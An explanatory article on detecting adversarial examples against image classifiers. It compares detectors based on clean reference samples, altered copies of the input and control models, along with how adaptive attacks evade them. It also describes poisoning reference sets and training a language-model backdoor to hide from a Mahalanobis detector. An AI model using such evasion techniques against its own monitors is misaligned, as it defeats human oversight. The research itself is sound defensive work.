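# Detecting adversarial inputs by comparison with clean samples and control models

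## What adversarial examples are and what an input detector does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier choose a different class. An input detector tries to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the model's output. Many detectors rely on a comparison with clean samples (inputs that nobody has manipulated), an altered copy of the input, or the output of a second model.

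*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains a much-reprinted example. GoogLeNet, a classifier for the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. Each value in the image changed by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

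Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a small change to the input can have a large effect on the output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. No single value moves by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of values, and a picture has thousands. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because it mostly cancels out in the sum.

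Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example relative to a clean input x that the classifier labels l. An input x′ is adversarial if it is close to x but the classifier gives it a label other than l. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the attacker's altered version, under a stated measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used measures. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of altered pixels.

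An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to the range from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by as much as 8 levels. For example, the attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change the red, green and blue values of every pixel at once.

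Unlike the L-infinity budget, the L2 budget lets an attacker change one value a lot if the others change little. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, hence 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the full 8 levels that the L-infinity budget allows gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for such pictures is 0.5, which allows the attacker to change every value by only about 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127 levels.

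These numbers are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, fixed 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, following thresholds in the earlier literature. The budget is meant to be small enough that no change within it alters the true label, because if an attacker really turned the panda into a gibbon, a classifier that answered "gibbon" would be correct. But many changes that exceed the budget, such as a slight rotation, also leave the object recognisable. Croce and colleagues therefore call resistance to these small changes a necessary but not sufficient test, and a detector's results at 8/255 have the same limitation.

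### How attackers find the change

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its gradient. For each input value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small shift would raise the model's loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes one step of full size in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

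where L is the loss and y the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients would be unlikely to do much better, and PGD became the default test.

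Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed size limit. It minimises the squared L2 distance plus a penalty that shrinks as the target class's score rises relative to the other classes. A setting called κ (kappa) controls how far the target's score must exceed the others. At κ = 0 the wrong class scores only just above the rest, while a high κ produces high-confidence errors. A detector tuned to low-confidence errors may miss high-confidence ones, and vice versa.

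Weak or badly tuned attacks make a defence look better than it is. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with two attacks of other types. They ran it on more than 50 published models. For 13 of these, robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack) was more than 10% lower than originally reported.

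Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four components, is a black-box attack that needs no gradient. It sends altered images to the model and works from the outputs, with 5,000 queries in the standard configuration. The other black-box method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model on labels obtained from the real one, attacks the substitute with gradients, and submits the results to the real model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 2,000 label queries were enough to train usable substitutes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough against commercial classifiers of the time, with misclassification rates of 96.19% for Amazon's and 88.94% for Google's. Keeping a model's or a detector's parameters secret therefore offers limited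 protection.

### Why rejecting an input looked easier

The obvious defence is a model that still classifies the altered picture correctly. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had managed this, and that the difficulty had led researchers to turn to detection. Defences have since improved, mainly through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust model in the RobustBench catalogue at 93.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it still misclassifies about one attacked image in four. The protection also reduces accuracy on clean images, to almost six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model.

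Detection seemed to avoid both difficulties, but that hope was at least partly misplaced. A detector only has to decide whether something is wrong with the input, not recognize that the picture shows a panda. It can also leave the model it protects unchanged, so an operator can add it to a system already in use. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) claims this advantage for its detector, Argos. However, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined, and a later proof showed that the difficulty of detection is closely linked to that of classification.

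### A score, a threshold and an action

A detector computes a detection score for the input, compares it with a threshold, and triggers an action if the score lies beyond the threshold. The system may reject the input, ask a human to review it, or fall back on something safer, such as a slower model or a default setting. The harm from a mistake depends on the action. For example, a false alarm that makes a car brake is worse than one that takes up a minute of a reviewer's time.

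A detector's scores and its threshold can fail separately. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector whose scores separated clean images from weakly attacked ones well. The detector still passed nearly all the attacked images as clean, because their scores were higher than those of clean images but far below the threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.001 would have caught over 99% of them. An operator could easily make this correction with examples of the attacked images, but usually doesn't have them.

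Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four attacked ones score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The detector flags everything above the threshold:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
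|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

AUC (also AUROC) summarizes how well the score separates attacked inputs from clean ones, without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one attacked and one clean image, and the attacked image scores higher in 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 17 of them, so the AUC is 85%. Researchers often compute the same figure from ranks, as in *Protego* (2025), a detector for vision transformers (a type of image network). In the example, this means sorting all nine scores from lowest to highest, adding the ranks of the attacked images (4 + 6 + 8 + 9 = 27), subtracting the smallest sum that four ranks could have (10), and dividing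 by the number of pairs (20).

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Argos caught 80.7% of attacks on average while flagging 5% of clean images, with an AUC of 93.4%. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors trained on attacked images, a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10 came with a 40% false positive rate, which they considered a failure in itself.

AUC can also fall below 50%, which means that attacked inputs tend to look *less* suspicious than clean ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports an example in which low confidence counts as suspicious. The AUC against PGD is 37% at a budget of 2/255 and 2.3% at 8/255, because PGD makes the model extremely confident in the wrong class. Flagging extreme confidence instead would work against this attack but fail against a Carlini-Wagner example with κ = 0, which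 the model only just misclassifies.

### What a detector can compare the input with

The simplest method is to compare a new input with a reference set of stored clean samples. The detector measures how far the input is from these samples, either in raw pixel values or, more often, in features, which are the values a network computes in its inner layers. If the model classifies an input as a panda but the input's features are far from those of known pandas, the input is suspect.

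A detector can also work without stored examples by comparing the input with an altered copy of itself. It might blur the picture or reduce the number of colours, run both versions through the protected model, and flag the input if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the assumption is that predictions on natural inputs stay stable under such changes. The review also describes a variant that switches off random parts of the network instead of altering the picture.

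Another method uses a control model, a second model that receives the same input. An adversarial example that fools one model may not fool the other, so disagreement between them suggests that the input is adversarial. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) groups this method with comparison against an altered copy of the input under the term "prediction inconsistency", since both look for outputs that should agree but don't.

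The remaining option is to collect attacked samples and train a classifier to draw a boundary between them and clean ones. *Feature Squeezing* objects that this takes a large number of adversarial examples and that the detector tends to overfit, learning the marks of the attacks in its training data and missing others. (The paper was promoting a rival method, but the objection is a fair one.)

Real detectors often combine these approaches. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses altered copies of the input and also compares features inside the protected model. Small add-on modules, trained on clean data, reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and a poor match suggests that the input is adversarial. For one vision transformer, the method used 80 modules, which together had about a third as many parameters as the model.

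"Input differentiation" is sometimes a convenient name for telling manipulated or unauthorised inputs from legitimate ones before the model's output is used. It is not an established technical term, and researchers mostly use "adversarial example detection" instead. "Unauthorised" is also broader than "adversarial", because it covers any input that the operator never meant to accept, such as a holiday photograph sent to a classifier for chest X-rays, even if nobody has tampered with it. Researchers call the problem of detecting such inputs out-of-distribution detection, and a detector that is good at one task may be poor at the other.

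### How much the attacker knows

Every figure for a detector depends on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the protected model alone. This is an oblivious attack.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can build a similar detector, defeat that one, and rely on transfer.
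- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters too, and can search directly for an input that fools the model and passes the detector at once.

The last two attackers use adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool both the model and the detector. Carlini and Wagner treat the oblivious attack as a minimum test that any detector should pass easily. A detector that fails it will also fail against adaptive attacks, but passing it shows much less about how well the detector works.

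The main score in the 2026 work on perturbation consistency measures how stable the model's prediction remains under small alterations of the input. Against PGD that ignored the detector, it reached an AUC of 80% at 4/255 and 73% at 8/255. When the attack also aimed at stability, the AUC fell to 9% and 5%, because the attacked images had become more stable than the clean ones. With this particular objective, however, an attacked image rarely both fooled the model and stayed stable. The experiments did not establish whether a stronger adaptive attack could achieve both more often.

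## Comparing an input with stored clean samples

The simplest comparison measures the pixel distance between a new picture and the clean pictures in the reference set. It works poorly because an adversarial example is by definition close to its original, so it is about as near to the reference set as the original was. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 per colour value, a CIFAR-10 image moves by an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so its distance from any stored photograph also changes by at most 1.74. By comparison, two photographs whose colour values all differ by a tenth of the full range are 5.5 apart.

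Comparing features is more promising than comparing raw pixels. A classifier computes its answer from the features in its last inner layer, so an attack that changes the answer has to change those features too. Carlini and Wagner add that a simple linear rule cannot classify pictures from raw pixels, so nobody should expect one to detect attacks from them either. The pixel-based detectors they tested gave reasonable protection against weak attacks on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, but failed against stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, even weak attacks often got past them.

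### The blank borders of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed a pixel-based detector that seemed to work on MNIST, but for a reason that turned out to be specific to that dataset. The detector uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The images in a collection vary most along the first patterns and hardly at all along the last ones. They found that adversarial examples have larger weights on the late patterns than clean images do.

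Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding. MNIST images have 784 pixels and so 784 patterns, and for each pattern they averaged the absolute weight over many images. Clean and attacked images had the same weights on the early patterns but very different weights on the late ones. They traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always 0 in clean images because the makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger frame. The late patterns consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack turns some border pixels slightly grey, which gives the late patterns weights never seen in clean images. In effect, the detector responded to borders that weren't black. On CIFAR-10, the same analysis showed no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

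An attacker who knows about the detector can also leave the late patterns unchanged. When Carlini and Wagner let their attack change only the early patterns, the detector missed the resulting inputs. This restriction doesn't make the attack much harder. Carlini and Wagner also attacked a classifier that used only the first 25 patterns, and it was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier.

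Applying the same analysis to features instead of pixels did not make it reliable. Xin Li and Fuxin Li (2016) applied principal component analysis to the values in each convolutional layer, trained a linear classifier on each layer's result, and accepted an input only if every classifier accepted it. Against an early attack on ImageNet pictures, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against Carlini-Wagner examples, it caught 62% on MNIST with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 40%. Because a clean image has to pass every layer's classifier, the false positives add up, and the full detector rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

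### Kernel density under the predicted class

Feinman and colleagues (2017) compared inputs in the last inner layer, and only with stored samples of the class that the model predicts. If the model assigns input x to class t, the score is

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in Xₜ

where Xₜ is the set of training samples of class t, f(x) stands for the features of x in the last inner layer, and σ controls how quickly a stored sample's contribution fades with distance. The detector flags the input if the score is below a threshold τ.

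With σ = 1, for example, three stored samples at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, and the score is their average, 0.39. If the distances are 2, 3 and 3, the score is 0.006. A clean picture of a panda should score high because many stored pandas are nearby, while an altered picture of a gibbon that the model classifies as a panda should have few nearby and score low.

The detector caught Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found the closest adversarial example to each CIFAR-10 test image and compared the two scores. In 80% of cases the adversarial example scored higher, so by this measure it was more typical of the wrong class than the original was of the right one. In those cases, any threshold τ that rejects the adversarial example also rejects the original.

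On MNIST, evading the detector takes a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it with an added penalty for low density until it scored better than half the training images. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The attack needed only 100 randomly chosen training samples to estimate the density. Keeping the reference set secret gave no protection against this attack, which worked equally well for an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the detector used.

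Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues found in *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) that the deeper an adversarial example travels into a network, the more it resembles the class that the attacker wants. This suggests why density in the last layer is such a poor guide. An attack has to leave a trace in the last inner layer, but by then it has also had the most opportunity to make the input look like a clean sample of the target class. Earlier layers may still carry signs of the original class, and most later detectors of this type use those layers.

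### Local dimension and distance to class means

Ma and colleagues (2018) measured how a sample's neighbours spread out around it. On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points. In a solid volume, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The exponent (2 for the sheet, 3 for the volume) is the dimension of the data around that spot. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates it from the distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ between the input and its k nearest clean samples:

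LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 1, …, k

With k = 4, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. Ma and colleagues expected attacked inputs to look like the second example, because an attack pushes the input off the region where clean data lie and leaves it at a similar distance from many samples. They computed the estimate in every layer and trained a small classifier on the results, so the method needs examples of both attacked and clean inputs.

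Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the stored samples with a summary of them. For each class c they computed the mean μ꜀ of the features, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

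The inverse matrix gives a shift more weight in directions where clean samples vary little. If two features are uncorrelated, a shift of 1 adds 0.01 to the score in a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but 4 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. The detector takes little compute to run because it stores only one mean per class and one matrix. However, it assumes that each class forms a single cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. It also gives an input inside the wrong class's cloud a score as low as a clean sample's.

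### Counting neighbours that disagree

Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel published in 2018, uses the neighbours' labels instead of their exact distances. In each layer, the detector finds the k stored samples whose features are closest to the input's and counts how many belong to a class other than the predicted one. The sum of these counts over all layers is the input's nonconformity. To judge whether this sum is unusual, the detector computes the same sum for each sample in a calibration set, which contains clean samples that are not among the stored ones, using their true labels in place of the predicted class. The input's credibility is the share of calibration samples whose nonconformity is at least as high as the input's.

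Suppose the detector uses four layers with 75 neighbours in each, and the network has labelled the input "panda". From the first layer to the last, 72, 63, 48 and 27 of the neighbours are not pandas, which gives a nonconformity of 210. Of 1,000 calibration samples, 12 have a nonconformity of 210 or more, so the credibility is 12/1,000 = 0.012. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.05, the detector rejects this input.

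A credibility of 0.012 does not mean that the input has a 1.2% chance of being clean. It means that about 1.2% of clean inputs are at least as odd as this one. A cut-off at 0.05 therefore rejects about 5% of clean inputs, provided that they resemble the calibration samples, and the share of attacks that it catches is a separate matter. (Papernot and McDaniel's method also computes the credibility of every other class and answers with the most credible one, so it can overrule the network as well as reject the input.)

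In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues compared several detectors on CIFAR-10. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours detected attacks poorly, with an AUC of only 51% to 62%, depending on the attack. They were promoting their own detector, so these figures may not show the older methods at their best. But the weak result has a plausible explanation, because, as Zizzo and colleagues point out, ordinary training does not arrange a network's features so that the distances between them are meaningful.

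### Adding attacked samples to the reference set

The latent neighbourhood graph, which Abusnaina and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores the features of both clean samples and known adversarial examples. When an input arrives, the detector builds a graph whose nodes are the input and stored samples, and links these nodes according to the distances between them. A graph neural network (a neural network that operates on graphs) then classifies the input's node as clean or adversarial.

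He and colleagues tested the graph and LID in two ways. For the "familiar" figures below, the training data included every type of attack in the test, while for the "new" figures it contained only Carlini-Wagner examples. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours does not train on attacks, so it has a single figure. All values are AUCs on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Deep k-Nearest Neighbours | LID, new | LID, familiar | Graph, new | Graph, familiar |
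|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.5% | 71.2% | 73.6% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 51.2% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoAttack | 52.1% | 55.6% | 56.3% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

The graph was excellent at detecting attacks it had trained on, and it kept its advantage against FGSM even without training on it. It lost most of that advantage against PGD and AutoAttack, which are much stronger, when it hadn't trained on them. FGSM may also have been easier to detect because He and colleagues gave it a budget of 0.05, compared with only 0.02 for PGD. Stored attacks therefore help mainly against similar attacks.

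He and colleagues also state that attackers who know the detection strategy can bypass both the graph and Deep k-Nearest Neighbours. They do not give either method's detection rate under such an attack, so readers cannot tell from this claim how much extra distortion the attacker needs.

### Shaping the features for the comparison

If a network's ordinary features make poor neighbours, one remedy is to train better ones. Zizzo and colleagues attached a small encoder to each of the first layers of a network. The encoder turns the layer's output into a shorter list of features, and they trained it on pairs of samples with a contrastive loss:

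J = ½D² for two samples of the same class

J = ½ max(0, 1 − D)² for two samples of different classes

where D is the distance between the two encoded samples. The loss pulls samples of one class together and pushes samples of different classes apart until they are at least 1 apart. In this space the detector looks up the 10 nearest training samples and counts the labels that differ from the prediction, as in Deep k-Nearest Neighbours.

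They also used adversarial training for both the network and the encoders, and designed an adaptive attack against the whole system. On MNIST, the AUC fell only slightly, from 99% under PGD to 98.2% under the adaptive attack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it fell from 90.6% to 81.1%. The network alone classified 28.9% of the adaptive attacks on SVHN correctly. With the detector, the system handled 51.3% safely, which is better than most reference-set methods have achieved against this type of attack, but nearly half the attacks still succeeded.

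### Tests on whole batches

Grosse and colleagues (2017) approached the problem as a question about groups. Given a set X of clean images and a set Y that is either all clean or all attacked, did both come from the same source? The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between the two sets:

MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here k is a similarity such as the exponential in the kernel density score, x and x′ come from X, and y and y′ come from Y. The value is large if images resemble members of their own set more than members of the other set. To test whether it is larger than expected by chance, the researcher repeatedly shuffles all the images into two new sets and recomputes the value each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a value at least as large as the original. A small p-value indicates that the sets differ.

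The exact test can in theory detect any difference between two distributions, but it takes too much computation, so Carlini and Wagner used the same fast approximation as Grosse and colleagues. With 100 Carlini-Wagner examples in the suspect set, the approximation found no significant difference (p > 0.05). On CIFAR-10, it still found none with 10,000 examples, the entire test set.

Even a successful batch test would be of limited use for guarding a model. It applies to a set that is wholly attacked or wholly clean, while an attacker can send one altered image among many ordinary ones. A positive result also doesn't identify the images responsible. Running the test on a batch of one doesn't help either. If Y contains a single image y, the first average depends only on the clean set and the second is k(y, y), which is always 1 for the exponential similarity. The only term that varies with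 y is −2 times the average similarity between y and the clean images, and that average is the kernel density score without the restriction to the predicted class.

### KoALA: two distances to the class centroids

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) stores only one vector per class, the centroid. For its CIFAR-10 classifier, this is the average of the class's training features. The detector finds the nearest centroid under two different distance measures. If both measures give the same class, the detector returns that class. Otherwise it flags the input.

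KoALA first rescales the features to be positive and add up to 1. One of its measures is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between centroid c and input p, Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ). The other, which Li and Shoukry call an L0 distance, counts the features whose gap |cᵢ − pᵢ| exceeds τ times the average gap. They set τ to 0.75.

A small example shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose there are six features, and the gaps are 0.05 for two of them and 0.005 for the other four. The average gap is 0.02 and the cut-off 0.015, so the L0 distance is 2. If all six gaps are 0.02, the average is the same but the L0 distance is 6. The KL divergence, which for small gaps grows roughly with the square of each gap, tends to be larger in the first case. An attacker with a limited budget must either concentrate the change in a few features or spread it over many, and Li and Shoukry expect either choice to upset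 one measure more than the other. (Their text describes L0 as the measure that reacts to concentrated changes. The arithmetic, and the caption of one of their own diagrams, suggest the opposite, but the detector only needs the measures to react differently.)

Li and Shoukry offer a proof that no attack can move both measures to the wrong class if three conditions hold. The centroids of the right and wrong classes must be far enough apart in at least one feature, both measures must give the right answer on the clean input, and the attack must change no feature by more than 3/16 of its original value. The 3/16 limit applies to features, but the limit on an attacker applies to pixels, and a network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

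In a test with PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 3,345 of 5,000 images met the conditions for KoALA's guarantee, and KoALA handled all of them correctly. It correctly handled 42% of the other 1,655. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions.

Li and Shoukry's main result is a recall of 97% on CIFAR-10 for an extended version of the detector, but they count an attacked image as a success if the detector flags it or if the model still classifies it correctly. The extended version flagged 71.3% of PGD, 73.5% of FGSM and 68.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples, all at 2/255. Accuracy on clean images is 87.0%, compared with 95.2% for the original classifier. The model also needs additional training before the two measures agree on clean images, so an operator cannot add KoALA to an already trained classifier without changing it.

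Li and Shoukry ran an adaptive attack that targeted both measures together, and they plot how it redistributes the change across the features. But the detection rates above come from standard attacks, and an operator cannot determine from that plot how often an informed attacker would evade detection.

### Functional attribution to a trusted set

All the detectors that work on features share a weakness, which is that an attacker can aim for features that look normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare inputs in another way. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record the loss on each input after every change. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for an input x is its average correlation with the samples zᵢ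 in a trusted set:

Score(x) = average over i of corr( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

where w stands for the changing weights, ℓ is the loss, and ŷ is the class that the unchanged model predicts for x. The detector has to use the predicted class because nobody knows the true label of a new input. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

The method is meant to catch unusual internal processing of any kind, but most of the tests use backdoors as the example. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, so that a trigger such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture produces an answer of the attacker's choice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must not disturb the model's normal performance, and therefore lies in directions in which the weights can change without much effect on clean inputs. For small changes, the covariance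 between two losses is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes how sharply the loss on trusted samples curves in each direction (β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure). If clean inputs have gradients only in sharply curved directions and triggered inputs only in flat ones, the expression is zero. In a small test network the separation was only partial, though still enough for detection.

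This argument applies less clearly to adversarial examples, which exploit a model that nobody has tampered with. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their results beyond backdoors as preliminary. In one experiment, they ran PGD examples through a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor. When they grouped the inputs by correlation, clean and adversarial images formed separate sub-clusters within each class. In another experiment, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the detection AUC was 98.2% for PGD, 97.2% for AutoAttack, 88.8% for Square Attack and 88.0% for FGSM, which was the weakest attack but the hardest to detect.

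These figures come from an offline version of the detector, which needs all the test inputs at once. It computes the correlation between every pair of inputs, places highly correlated inputs close together on a map, and measures each input's distance to the 10 nearest trusted samples. Attacked inputs may correlate with one another and form a cluster, which makes them easier to find. A system that has to judge each input as it arrives lacks this advantage, so the figures do not show how well the method would work there. The detector is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor with the standard 2,000 weight changes.

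Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test an adversarial example designed to evade functional attribution. Their closest test used a language model whose backdoor they had trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis AUC was 66.0% on this model, compared with 94.3% on a model with an ordinary backdoor, while functional attribution reached 100%. This confirms that someone who controls the training can hide a backdoor from a feature-based detector. The training did not target functional attribution, so the result does not show that functional attribution would detect a backdoor trained to evade it.

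### When the reference set is stale, small or poisoned

Every detector in this section treats the stored samples as normal and flags inputs that differ from them, so it may flag legitimate inputs that the samples don't cover. In another experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, a language model had learned to judge sums as either of two characters would, Alice correctly and Bob with a systematic error. The trusted set contained only Alice's cases, and the detector separated Bob's from them perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. This is the desired result if Bob is an intruder, but if he is a legitimate user whom the operator forgot to include, the detector will repeatedly raise false alarms.

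A reference set becomes stale in much the same way. If a factory replaces its camera or a road camera records its first snow, clean inputs drift away from the stored ones, and their scores become more suspicious without any attack. In a test that roughly approximates this mismatch, Lyons Keenan and colleagues added noise to every trusted image while looking for a backdoor. With strong noise, the AUC of the plain average correlation stayed at 98.5%. A variant that averages within each class and takes the highest result fell from 99.7% to 71.7%, although it had done better than the plain average on clean data. Updating the model also makes a reference set stale, because features from the old and new networks are not comparable. The operator then has to run all the stored samples through the new model and recalibrate.

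The number of samples needed depends on the score. Functional attribution needs few. In the same backdoor test, the per-class variant reached an AUC of 98.8% with 50 trusted samples, and using more than 250 improved it only slightly. The Mahalanobis distance needs more, because the covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more samples than features. With 512 features and 250 samples, the operator has to adjust the matrix before using it. For Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, credibility changes in steps of 0.001 with 1,000 calibration samples and in steps of 0.02 with 50. With only 50, a single unusual sample can decide whether an input's credibility falls below 0.05.

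Adding more samples does not help if they are poorly chosen. Zizzo and colleagues removed training samples that the network misclassified after an encoder was added, and this improved both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Adding adversarial examples that the network had classified correctly made detection worse.

The most serious case is an attacker who can add samples to the reference set, for instance because the system automatically stores inputs it has accepted. The effect of a planted sample depends on the method. Under kernel density, a sample with the same features as the planned attack adds 1/|Xₜ| to the attack's score, or about 0.00017 in a class of 6,000. This could be enough to get the attack accepted if clean inputs also have very low scores. In the nearest-neighbour example above, one planted "panda" would replace at most one neighbour with a different label in each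 of the four layers, which would reduce the nonconformity from 210 to no less than 206. The attacker would probably need many such samples to get the input accepted.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured how contamination of the trusted set affects backdoor detection. When 1% of the set carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUC of the per-class variant fell from 99.7% to 98.8%, and at 5% it fell to 87.8%. The plain average was less sensitive and fell from 98.4% to 93.1% at 5%. Samples with a different trigger had almost no effect even at 5%, so contamination mainly weakens detection of attacks that use the same trigger.

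## Comparing an input with a cleaned or altered copy of itself

A detector can compare the protected model's predictions for an input and an altered copy of it, which avoids many of the problems of a stored reference set. The alteration must undo enough of an attacker's change to affect the prediction, while leaving the prediction for a clean input almost unchanged. These requirements conflict because an alteration strong enough to remove an attack usually also removes some genuine detail.

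### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* starts from the observation that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which attackers can exploit. The detector removes some of this detail with up to three filters, called squeezers.

The first squeezer reduces the colour depth. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits, only 16 values remain, spaced 17 levels apart on the original scale of 0 to 255. A red value of 120 becomes 119. If an attacker raises it to 124, it still becomes 119, so the change disappears. But if the attacker raises it to 128, it becomes 136, so rounding more than doubles the change, from 8 levels to 17.

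Reducing the colour depth works best on MNIST, where a single bit per pixel is enough. Every value below 0.5 becomes black and the rest become white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Reducing the colour depth let the classifier correctly label every Carlini-Wagner L-infinity example, all of which it had previously got wrong. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

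Rounding cannot undo an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, so the detector also uses median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window and so removes isolated extreme values. On CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 window raised the classifier's accuracy on four such attacks from 0% to at least 76%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. The third squeezer, non-local means, finds similar patches in a wider area of the picture and averages them. It reduces accuracy on clean images less, to 91.18%, but helps little against attacks on a few pixels.

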